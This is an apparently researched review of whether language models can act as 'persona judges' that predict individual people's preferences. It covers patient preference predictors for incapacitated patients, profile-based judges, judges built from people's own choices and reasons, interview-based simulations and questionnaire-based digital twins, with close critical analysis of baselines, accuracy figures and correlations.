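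*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 follow-up by Cheng and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on patients who differed more from one another. The patients chose between two donor kidneys, which varied in how long they would work and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted one held-out choice for each of 605 patients. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the patient's other choices and 80.0% after seeing five. With five examples, its average stated confidence was about 79 out of 100, which matched its accuracy far more closely than couples' confidence matched theirs in earlier studies. That average doesn't show whether GPT-4 was less confident in the predictions it was more likely to get wrong.

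The patients in both tests were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated them from real patients' responses, and in the kidney study the choices came from a statistical model of those responses. Artificial patients who weigh every option by the same formula should be easier to predict than people who misread a question or change their minds. Neither study's summary includes a majority baseline. Most people presumably prefer a kidney that lasts longer and arrives sooner, so much of the 75.5% could come from knowing what patients generally want. The 4.5-point gain from seeing more of a patient's choices is better evidence that the model learned something about individuals.

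Cheng and colleagues describe the 70.5% accuracy as comparable to that of human surrogates. But the relatives' 68% accuracy came from different questions, mostly about whether to accept life-saving treatment at all. A fair comparison would require both to predict the same people's answers to the same questions.

The third test used real people. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built ACPAgent, a GPT-4o-based system that recommends whether a person should receive CPR. Fifteen adults in Singapore told it which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each, they made their own choice, read the system's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went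 into the prompt for the next scenario.

Participants agreed with 65 of ACPAgent's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite. ACPAgent therefore matched only 56 of their 75 original choices (74.7%). Giving the most popular answer in each scenario would have matched 53, according to a count of the published decisions. A lead of three choices among 15 people is far too small to show that the system captured anything about individuals.

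In the nine reversals, the system's reasons may have helped people work out what they really wanted, or may simply have persuaded them to accept its answer. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Any test of a persona judge will likewise partly measure persuasion if the target people see the judge's answer before giving their own.

### Whether the more accurate stand-in should decide

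*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted such a predictor 18 years after the original proposal. Better accuracy would remove only some of the objections to using one.

According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, critics of the population-based predictor said that it fails to respect a patient's autonomy because it draws on what similar people want and ignores the patient's own reasons. Its defenders responded by proposing a personalised version. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If a patient's messages and records show what they wanted, relatives and doctors can read them directly, with more context than a model would preserve. If they don't, the model can at best fall back on what similar people want, though its answer would sound specific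 to this patient.

Marchegiani's argument is strongest when a patient has left either one clear statement or no evidence at all. Many patients will instead leave dozens of clues that are each too weak to settle the question. Statistical models are good at combining such clues, and the kidney study gives a small example, since none of a patient's five earlier choices was about the same pair of kidneys. But a family couldn't easily tell whether a prediction was based on these clues or on the average patient. A developer could help by showing what the same model predicts without the personal records.

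Another objection is that patients care who chooses their treatment as well as which treatment they get. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to make treatment decisions for them. A woman may want her husband to decide even if he might get it wrong, and a treatment predictor leaves that preference out. Overruling him because the predictor is more accurate could go against her wishes even if she got the treatment she wanted.

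Most patients in an earlier survey also supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, and the two wishes are compatible if the predictor only advises. Shalowitz and colleagues described three arrangements. The predictor could inform the surrogate or replace them, or people could choose between these in an advance directive. The last option accommodates both kinds of preference, but many people never complete a directive, so hospitals would still need a default for the rest.

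Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. One described it as a road map to start from, and others valued evidence beyond their own guess. The remaining five would not have used one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests and had not tried to predict the patient's choice.

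Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Part of the burden is not knowing what the patient wanted, so supporters of a predictor might hope that it would also make the surrogate's job less painful. Nobody has yet shown that it does, and a surrogate who goes against the prediction could feel worse.

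The surrogates supported the predictor on the condition that they control whether and how to use it, even if the patient would have wanted something different. They also worried that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care, and that the predictions might be biased against minority groups.

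## Building a judge from a profile of the person

A persona judge built from a profile receives a short description of the target person and relies on whatever the language model already associates with people like that. Unlike the models that predicted Swiss patients' wishes about CPR, it does not first learn from survey data how people's backgrounds relate to what they want. A developer can build one in an afternoon, because it needs no interviews with the person or record of their past choices.

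### The procedure

The developer first chooses the profile fields. Age, sex, education, job, country and religion are common, mainly because surveys already collect them. As described earlier, the prompt then gives the profile, the user's question and two answers in random order, and asks for a choice and a certainty score. It should also explain what the scores mean. In Dong and colleagues' prompt, 1 to 20 means that the profile offers little or no evidence, and 81 to 100 means that it offers "direct and explicit evidence".

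The wording of the profile also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that models stereotyped less and matched real groups better when the prompt was written as an interview or used a name to hint at the person's background.

### When the profile says nothing relevant

The profile of the woman who asked a chatbot how to tell her manager that she wants to work fewer hours might say that she is 46, married, Catholic, and a nurse with a degree. It might not mention that she gets flustered in meetings and likes to have the words in front of her, which is why she preferred the short script to the page of options.

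The judge still has to answer. It can simply guess which answer most people would like, or it can make up a connection between the profile and one of the answers. It could decide that she would want the script because nurses are short of time, but the profile would equally support her wanting the page of options, because nurses are used to weighing up treatments.

Dong and colleagues call this problem *persona sparsity*, meaning that the profile contains too little information relevant to the choice. Even a long profile can be sparse for one question and informative for another. This woman's job is little help in predicting how she likes advice presented, but it might help a lot in predicting her views on nurses' strikes.

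Profiles drawn from real behaviour have the same gaps. For *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) wrote 826 profiles from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. Up to 30.8% of the profiles contained nothing about music, and only 8.3% named an artist or a song, so the profiles were a poor basis for predicting what someone would listen to.

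Sometimes the profile contains a clue, but using it takes an extra step of reasoning. The way someone talks about sport may reveal their personality, which psychologists have linked to how people cope with distress. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with 3,504 invented personas and found that current methods mostly relied on surface similarity between the profile and the question. Its correct answers came from psychological theory, so it measures reasoning, not how well a model predicts a real person's taste.

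### The first careful test

In 2024, Dong and colleagues ran the first careful test of profile-based judges, using models that are now several generations old. Their main dataset was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots, scored the answers and described themselves. They also used Reddit posts, essays people wrote in response to upsetting news articles, and questions from American opinion surveys. Of the four models tested, GPT-4 was the best on average.

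| Dataset | What GPT-4 had to pick | With profile | Without profile | Passed the certainty filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The answer the user scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% | 120 of 991 |
| Opinion surveys | The answer the respondent gave | 63.5% | 57.5% | 480 of 3,015 |
| Empathy essays | The essay the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% | 4 of 506 |
| Reddit posts | The post the person wrote | 94.6% | not tested | 243 of 523 |

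(The paper's caption attributes the comparison with and without a profile to another model, Command R+, but the figures with a profile are identical to GPT-4's.)

Random guessing would get 50% on every row. On PRISM, GPT-4 achieved about four-fifths of its lead over random guessing without a profile, simply by recognising the better answer. The nine profile fields added 4.3 percentage points. In a separate run with only the user's religion in the profile, GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time, so the other eight fields apparently contributed nothing. They mattered more for the opinion questions, where accuracy fell from about 63% to 59% when GPT-4 knew only the respondent's religion.

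The Reddit score is high because the test mostly rewards matching text to the profile. The dataset's creators picked posts that reveal facts about their writers, such as one about watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which reveals the writer's rough age. The empathy essays also test authorship, but they contain fewer clues because most people respond similarly to a sad story.

### What the certainty filter keeps

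Dong and colleagues proposed dealing with persona sparsity by keeping only the judgements the model was sure about, using a confidence threshold of 80 out of 100. These are the results on PRISM, calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Judgements that passed | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 120 of 991 | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| Command R+ | 149 of 1,001 | 89.3% | 68.9% |
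| Llama 3 70B | 758 of 998 | 75.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 773 of 1,000 | 67.3% | 59.5% |

For GPT-4 and Command R+, the judgements that pass the filter are much more accurate, but the filter discards more than 85% of the data. The share of judgements that meet the same certainty threshold also varies widely by model. It was three-quarters for Llama 3 70B, but only 2 of 3,015 for Command R+ on the opinion questions.

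A more serious problem is that the filter keeps many comparisons that anyone could judge. When GPT-4 knew only the user's religion, 92 of 995 judgements still passed, and 88% of those were right. Religion can hardly have supplied direct and explicit evidence about 92 pairs of chatbot answers. Dong and colleagues explain that many PRISM pairs differ so much in quality that the preferred answer is obvious whoever the user is. A developer who uses the filter to evaluate a personalised chatbot may therefore be left with the cases where personalisation matters least.

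It came closer to working as intended on the opinion questions, where neither answer is better written. On those questions, 480 judgements passed with the full profile and 10 with religion alone.

Other research also suggests caution about certainty scores. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, on factual questions, a model's stated confidence better predicts whether it will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right. An alternative is to ask a panel of model judges and measure how much they agree. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) did this for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different groups of people. The panel's agreement with the real outcomes, measured by kappa, was 0.14 across all tests and 0.29 for the 49% of tests on which its vote was clearest. Some of that gain could be luck, because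 this threshold was one of four the researchers tried. Predicting what a crowd will do is also a different task from predicting one person's choice.

### Whether the model or the profile is the limit

To see whether a better model might beat GPT-4's 63% accuracy on opinion questions with the same profiles, Dong and colleagues gave the profiles to people. Thirty American crowd workers predicted the answers to 300 of the questions, with three workers on each. The majority vote of the three was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, a difference of three questions. Individual workers were right 59.6% of the time.

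Two workers who read the same profile gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the profiles contained clear evidence, careful readers should have agreed far more often. Both results suggest that the profile is the main limit. They don't prove it, because crowd workers and GPT-4 could share mistaken stereotypes and overlook a real pattern.

A regression is a better test, because it learns the pattern from people's real answers instead of guessing it. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted one to each of ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They measured the *persona effect*, the influence of a person's characteristics on their answers, as the share of the variance in ratings that the profile explains. It ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%.

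Part of the reason is that the texts themselves differ so much. In the dataset on offensive comments, the profile explains 2.9% of the variance and the text 29.0%. If we set aside the text's share, the profile explains 2.9/71.0, or about 4%, of the disagreement among people rating the same comment. The typical error of a prediction shrinks by

1 − √(1 − share explained),

which here is only 2%. By the same calculation, the profile explains between 1% and 15% of the disagreement in the ten datasets, and even 15% would reduce the typical error by only about 8%.

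Profiles can be far more informative than this. When Hu and Collier predicted how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, the profile explained 72% of the variance. That profile covered people's views and habits as well as their demographics, and American voting follows such characteristics closely. Preferring one chatbot answer to another is probably closer to rating a comment than to voting for a president, though none of the ten datasets tested such preferences directly.

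They then checked how much of the available information a language model uses. On 21 questions from the same election survey, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, one of the best models they tested at that size, captured about 81% of the variance that a regression could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the model often captured almost none. On text ratings, adding a profile to GPT-4's prompt slightly reduced the variance its answers explained in three of four datasets (from 56% to 53%, 16% to 12% and 34% to 33%). In the fourth dataset, on irony, the variance explained rose from 3% to 5%.

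So a stronger model could recover some of what is missing, but there usually isn't much to recover. Anyone planning a profile-based judge can check this cheaply by fitting a regression that predicts a pilot group's real answers from their profile fields. The regression may miss complicated patterns, so poor predictions don't rule out a useful judge, but they are a reason to collect better information before paying for a large simulation.

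### Newer models and richer profiles

Newer models give similar results with demographic profiles. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of information about PRISM users.

| What o3 knew about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| The user's description of their own values | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| How much the user valued qualities such as fluency and factuality | 63.6% |
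| How the user said a chatbot should behave | 64.2% |
| The last two, plus a persona that o3 inferred from past conversations | 66.2% |

Demographics added about one percentage point, and the user's own statements about what they want from a chatbot added at most two. o3's scores are lower than GPT-4's in 2024, but this doesn't show that o3 is a worse judge, because Dong and colleagues made GPT-4's comparisons easier by removing refusals and pairs that the user scored almost equally.

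On a harder set of PRISM comparisons, chosen because personal taste seemed to matter in them, demographics raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 54.0% to 54.2% and of Llama 3.1 8B from 52.0% to 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the 8B model on people's choices, with no information about who had made them, and it scored 63.3%. Learning what PRISM's users generally like therefore raised the 8B model's accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 1 point from knowing a particular user's demographics.

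A profile can also make a judge worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether 23 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families could reproduce how groups of people rate texts. Of the 12 models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, adding a demographic profile helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. Larger models gained no more from a profile than smaller ones.

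The average also hides differences between groups. Profiles moved the instruction-trained models slightly closer to the ratings of white people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling these models to judge as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, but telling the models to judge as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. These judges make the mistake that Cronbach warned about, treating weak information as if it were strong. The test concerns groups, so it is more relevant to the distribution claim than the individual one, but a judge that exaggerates a group's difference will also tend to misjudge its members.

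In search evaluation, a persona often has little effect. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) found that most models gave nearly the same relevance ratings with a persona as without one, and that personas did not consistently improve agreement with people.

Richer profiles look more promising when they concern what is being judged. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges that read a summary of someone's listening history did at least as well as judges that read the history itself.

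But a relevant profile doesn't guarantee that a judge will predict a person's preferences well. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that tailors its reports to a scientist's interests, and had 21 computer science researchers use it. The researchers chose five papers that reflected their interests, then said whether they were satisfied with the assistant's description of them, its suggestions and its reports. Four language model judges received the same papers, other context and six worked examples, and predicted whether each user was satisfied. None did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

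### Why agreement with outsiders is not enough

Some recent studies report much higher accuracy for persona judges. In September 2026, Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to score personalised answers and checked it against nine computer science graduate students. The students read a profile and two answers and picked the more personalised and useful one. Over 419 individual judgements, the model agreed with the students' majority choice 90.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80.

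But the students were outsiders, and nobody asked the people whose posts the profiles came from. If a profile says someone loves hiking, a student and a model will probably both choose the answer that mentions hiking, even though the person described may find it irritating. Li and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes forced a user's interests into an answer, as when a reply to a question about hazardous incidents was framed around *Barbie* and a Japanese cartoon. Someone looking for signs of personalisation could easily mark that reply as a success.

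We can work out how little the agreement figure tells us about the profile's owner. When there are two options, a judge that disagrees with the outsiders must be right whenever they are wrong, and wrong whenever they are right. The judge's accuracy can therefore differ from theirs by at most the rate of disagreement:

|judge's accuracy − outsiders' accuracy| ≤ 1 − agreement.

If the outsiders correctly identify the owner's preference 63% of the time, as the crowd workers did on opinion questions, a judge that agrees with them 90% of the time is between 53% and 73% accurate. High agreement is good evidence of the judge's accuracy only if the outsiders are accurate, and checking that requires asking the owners.

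Agreement can also fall sharply when the task becomes more personal. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), persona judges agreed with human raters on 89.5% of comparisons with the original prompts, but on 50.0% with a small set of personalised prompts. The human raters agreed with one another on only 40.0% of the personalised comparisons.

Balepur and colleagues tested a research assistant with both simulated and real users. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the simulated users' profiles, preferred the assistant's tailored suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. One of the researchers rated a sample without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. However, five real users who tried an early version liked the tailored and generic suggestions about equally often, roughly 60% of the time. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but a developer with only the first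 two results would have had no reason to doubt that users wanted the tailored suggestions.

Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language technology conference in 2025 and found that only two included a study with real end users. Seventeen relied on language model judges, and ten of those tested whether the judges were reliable.

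## Building a judge from the person's own answers and reasons

The profile of the woman who wants to work fewer hours leaves out that she likes to have a script in front of her. Her past choices might show this if she has picked scripts before. She might also say so when explaining a choice, or mention in a long interview that she gets flustered in meetings. These choices, explanations and interview answers would give a judge more information than a profile does, but someone has to collect them from her.

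The times below are averages from four studies. *PERSONAJUDGE* timed people giving their choices and reasons. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used short interviews, and *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used long ones. Peng and colleagues built their digital twins from a long questionnaire.

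| Input | What the person does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Picks the better of two answers | About 1 minute per pair |
| Reasons | Watches a replay of each choice and explains it aloud | About 5 more minutes per pair |
| Short interview | Answers open questions about one kind of product | 30 minutes |
| Long interview | Talks about their life and their views on society | 2 hours |
| Long questionnaire | Answers more than 500 set questions | 2 hours 25 minutes |

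### Learning from past choices and reasons

The simplest method is to put some of the person's earlier choices into the prompt. Each example contains a conversation, two answers and the person's choice. The model predicts which answer the person would choose from a new pair of answers. A developer can pick the examples at random or retrieve the most relevant ones, as *EpiPersona* (2026) does.

*PERSONAJUDGE*, released in July 2026, tested how much such examples help. Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing A, B or neutral. Twenty-one judged which answer was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless, with ten people doing both. Each person judged 100 conversations per criterion, making 4,200 judgements in total. The website logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards they watched a replay of each session and explained how they had understood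 the conversation, compared the answers and reached a decision.

For each annotator, the researchers kept 60 judgements for testing and drew examples from the other 40. The model predicted each judgement in two steps:

1. It saw examples balanced between neutral judgements and clear preferences, and predicted whether the annotator would have a preference at all. If not, the prediction was neutral.
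2. Otherwise, it saw examples in which the annotator had picked a side, and predicted A or B.

The researchers tested 64 combinations of model, number of examples and example content. Accuracy averaged 48.0% on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness, compared with 45.2% and 49.6% for the same models without examples and 33.3% for random guessing. The content of the examples affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

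| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Adding people's reasons to their choices raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically reliable. Adding logs of their behaviour lowered accuracy, whether or not the examples included reasons. If a log shows that someone scrolled back to answer B, they may have liked it or been confused by it. The researchers used raw lists of events, so a short summary of the same behaviour might work better.

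The setting the researchers recommend uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that include reasons. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points more than the same model without examples. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the setting after trying all 64 on the same judgements. After they corrected for the number of settings, only three differed reliably from the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

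The recommended setting also takes a lot of the annotator's time. Each step has its own eight examples, so one prediction can use up to 16. Collecting 16 examples with reasons takes about an hour and a half, and the full pool of 40 took each annotator about four hours. Accuracy barely improved beyond four examples, so a developer could collect fewer.

### Testing the claim of individual insight

The researchers say that their judge captures something "genuine but modest" about individuals. Part of their evidence comes from judgements in which an annotator disagreed with the majority label among the three annotators who judged that pair. This happened in 20% of harmlessness judgements and 23% of helpfulness judgements. The judge correctly predicted the annotator's choice in 36.7% and 36.0% of these cases, respectively. The researchers count this as a real signal because a predictor that always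 gives the majority label would get every one of these cases wrong.

But zero is too low a baseline, because choosing at random among the three labels would be right 33.3% of the time. A judge with no examples would also be right whenever it happened to disagree with the majority in the same way as the person.

Two other comparisons look more convincing. On harmlessness, the judge departed from the consensus in 59% of the cases where the annotator did, and in 48% of the cases where the annotator agreed with the consensus. On helpfulness, the rates were 57% and 42% (all four are calculated from the published results). When both the judge and the annotator departed from the consensus, they chose the same label 62% of the time on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness, compared with 50% by chance.

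A judge could produce even these patterns without using any information about the annotator. An annotator can differ from the majority only on pairs where the three annotators disagreed, and these are often close calls, on which any judge would differ from the majority more often. If two people chose A and the third was neutral, neutral was probably a more sensible verdict than B, so a judge that simply reads the answers well will also tend to favor neutral over B.

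A comparison with examples from other annotators gives better evidence. With the annotator's own examples, the judge scored 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness. With another annotator's examples, it scored 45.0% and 47.1% on the same judgements, so the judge does learn something about the person. But on helpfulness, another annotator's examples seem to have lowered the score below what it was with no examples, so part of the 4.4-point gap is due to misleading examples.

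Even with that knowledge, the judge did not reliably beat the simple rule of always giving each annotator's most frequent label. Averaged over all settings, it scored 1.9 points lower than the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The recommended setting scored eight or nine points higher than the rule, but it again had the advantage of being picked afterwards.

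The first step balances neutral and non-neutral examples, so they don't show how often the annotator is neutral. The simple rule relies on that frequency, so leaving it out may have put the method at a disadvantage. Stating it in the prompt would be an easy improvement to try.

### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues first released their interview study in 2024. The November 2026 version reruns the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For the original study, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed an existing sociological protocol that begins with the person's life story and moves on to topics such as arrests and politics. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

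To simulate someone, the researchers put the transcript into the prompt and asked the model how that person would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They compared this with simulations based on the person's demographics, a paragraph they had written about themselves, or their answers to other survey questions. The last column shows how far each method closed the gap between giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

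| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

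This is much stronger evidence of insight into individuals than *PERSONAJUDGE* provides. Simulations based on interviews and surveys also agreed more often with the person (73%) than with a generic simulation (64%). Demographic simulations agreed more often with the generic simulation (75%) than with the person (61%).

But the interview's advantage over demographics may have shrunk. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the original normalised accuracies as about 0.85 for interviews and 0.70 for demographics. That is a gap of 15 points, compared with 11 in the new version.

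An interview helps partly because people mention things that bear on later questions. Even after the researchers screened out near-duplicate questions, the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Interviews did not help predict behaviour in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predictions from demographics were off by 0.27, and guessing the average choice in each game was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players tended to choose what would earn them the most, and giving them more information about the person didn't change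 that.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data. Participants did not choose between chatbot answers in the study, so its results may not apply to persona judges.

### Digital twins built from questionnaires

Long questionnaires are easier to collect and share than interviews. Toubia and colleagues' dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In a first test, models given these answers predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% when normalised.

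Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, recruited the same people for the 19 studies described earlier. The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The correlation was reliably above zero for 97 of the 164 outcomes.

None of the other models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, did better than the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which reached a correlation of 0.23. The twins' answers were also closer to those the same model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

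A test with newer models found similarly small gains. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. Models were given 500 people's answers from before 2023 and asked to predict the same people's later answers. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers exactly. Background facts raised this to 50.7%, a summary of past answers to 52.1%, and adding the most relevant past answers to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of the three models tested, at 53.6%.

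### How normalised accuracy can be high when correlation is low

A single set of predictions can produce both a high normalised accuracy and a low correlation, such as 0.88 and 0.20. Suppose 80 of 100 people choose answer A and 20 choose B, and 86 of the 100 make the same choice on a retest. A judge predicts B for ten people, four of them correctly, and A for the other 90.

| | Person chose A | Person chose B |
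|---|---|---|
| Judge predicted A | 74 | 16 |
| Judge predicted B | 6 | 4 |

The judge is right 78 times, for a normalised accuracy of 78/86, or 0.91. But the correlation between its predictions and people's choices is

r = (74 × 4 − 6 × 16) / √(80 × 20 × 90 × 10) ≈ 0.17.

The accuracy is high because most people chose A and the judge usually predicted A. The correlation depends instead on whether the judge predicted B for the right people, which it mostly failed to do.

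The published figures also come from different kinds of tests. The first tests of both interviews and twins used well-known surveys and experiments, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new. Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations across people. The original interview study calculated them across questions for each person, which gives credit for predicting generally popular answers.

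In the interview study, demographic simulations correlated with people's five main personality traits at 0.73, but they missed by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the average score. The correlation probably reflected which traits most people score higher on. With interviews and surveys, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47 points, which is clearer evidence that the model had learned about individuals.

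### Relevant information matters more than length

Much of what people say in a long interview or questionnaire adds little to the predictions. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because the remaining fragments came from a conversation that covered someone's whole life. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's questionnaire with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results.

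A few well-chosen answers can work better than the full record. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether people in the *Twin-2K-500* dataset would buy various products at a given price. They had a language model propose traits that might affect the decision, look for evidence of each in people's earlier answers, and keep the traits that improved predictions for a small training group. This left two traits, restraint in spending and a dislike of common brands, and the evidence for both came from only seven survey questions.

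The researchers then tested this short profile on 30 new people and 20 new products, comparing the predictions with the choices people made on two occasions. Given the full record, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, correctly predicted 57% of the choices from the first occasion and 56% from the second. Given the short profile and rules for using it, the same model correctly predicted 62% and 63%. Larger models that read the full record did not reliably do better than the small model with the short profile. People repeated 85% of their own choices, which is still more than 20 percentage points above the small model's best results.

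Deng, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about interviews. An AI interviewer asked homeowners about windows and doors, either with follow-up questions or from a fixed list. Follow-up questions drew out more words, 952 on average against 609. The researchers used the transcripts to predict how each person would react to advertisements and rank marketing claims. Interviews improved predictions over demographics alone, but the follow-up questions did not improve them further.

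Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement did improve the predicted ratings. For a judge of chatbot answers, the equivalent would be the person's past choice between answers to a similar question, which takes about a minute to provide.

The study also suggests why extra background has limited value. The simulated homeowners tended to weigh an advertisement carefully, while the real ones often described a quick reaction, especially to pictures and videos. Adding more detail about a person's life will not correct this difference.

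### Training a model on people's answers

A developer can also train the model on many people's answers instead of relying on what fits in a prompt. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download and modify, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. Training raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. That is 79% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2%, so training did not make up for the missing information about each person.

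Decision trees, a much older statistical method, reached 72.6% from demographics and survey answers alone, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with both interviews and surveys. A simple method like this is worth trying first when a developer already has many people's answers to the target questions. It is less useful for judging chatbot answers, because each new pair of answers is one that nobody has judged before.

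Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model, *HumanLM*, to respond to new material. Their data included 216,000 real responses from 26,000 people, such as comments on news videos, book reviews and advice to strangers. A model trained to imitate the exact wording matched people's tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. *HumanLM* instead learns to describe what lies behind a response, including the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions and stance. During training, a second language model compares these descriptions with the real response and rewards the ones that fit.

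A different language model then scored how well the finished responses matched the real ones, from 0 to 100. *HumanLM* averaged 13.2, compared with 9.5 for the same model without the training. It beat the strongest alternative by 16.3% on average, but its scores were still very low. They ranged from 6.1 for people's messages to chatbots, where it had no user profile, to 25.6 for opinions on personal dilemmas.

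Wu and colleagues also had 111 people write a reply to a Reddit post and then compare it with three simulated replies. *HumanLM*'s reply got the highest similarity rating from 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. This is a more direct test than the automatic scores because the people being simulated judged the replies themselves. But it tests whether a model can write what someone would write, while a persona judge has to predict which answer they would choose.

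### Which people are hard to simulate

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, the judge's accuracy ranged across annotators from 38% to 57% on harmlessness and from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. The judge did worst with people who often chose neutral, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between an annotator's rate of neutral answers and the judge's accuracy was −0.89. Language models seem to choose neutral too rarely. Annotators were neutral in 44% of harmlessness judgements, but the models predicted neutral at most 2% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% with them. A developer can check for this problem by comparing how often the judge and the person choose neutral.

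The judge was also less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the other annotators, even after the researchers accounted for neutrality. Jia and colleagues found the same for people with unusual patterns of answers. Spouses likewise made larger errors about each other's unusual tastes.

Some people may be easy to simulate on one task but not on another. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who were often neutral on one were often neutral on the other (a correlation of 0.73), but the judge's accuracy for a person on one task was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on the other (0.18). Ten people are too few to be sure, but developers shouldn't assume that a judge that works for someone on one task will work for them on the next.

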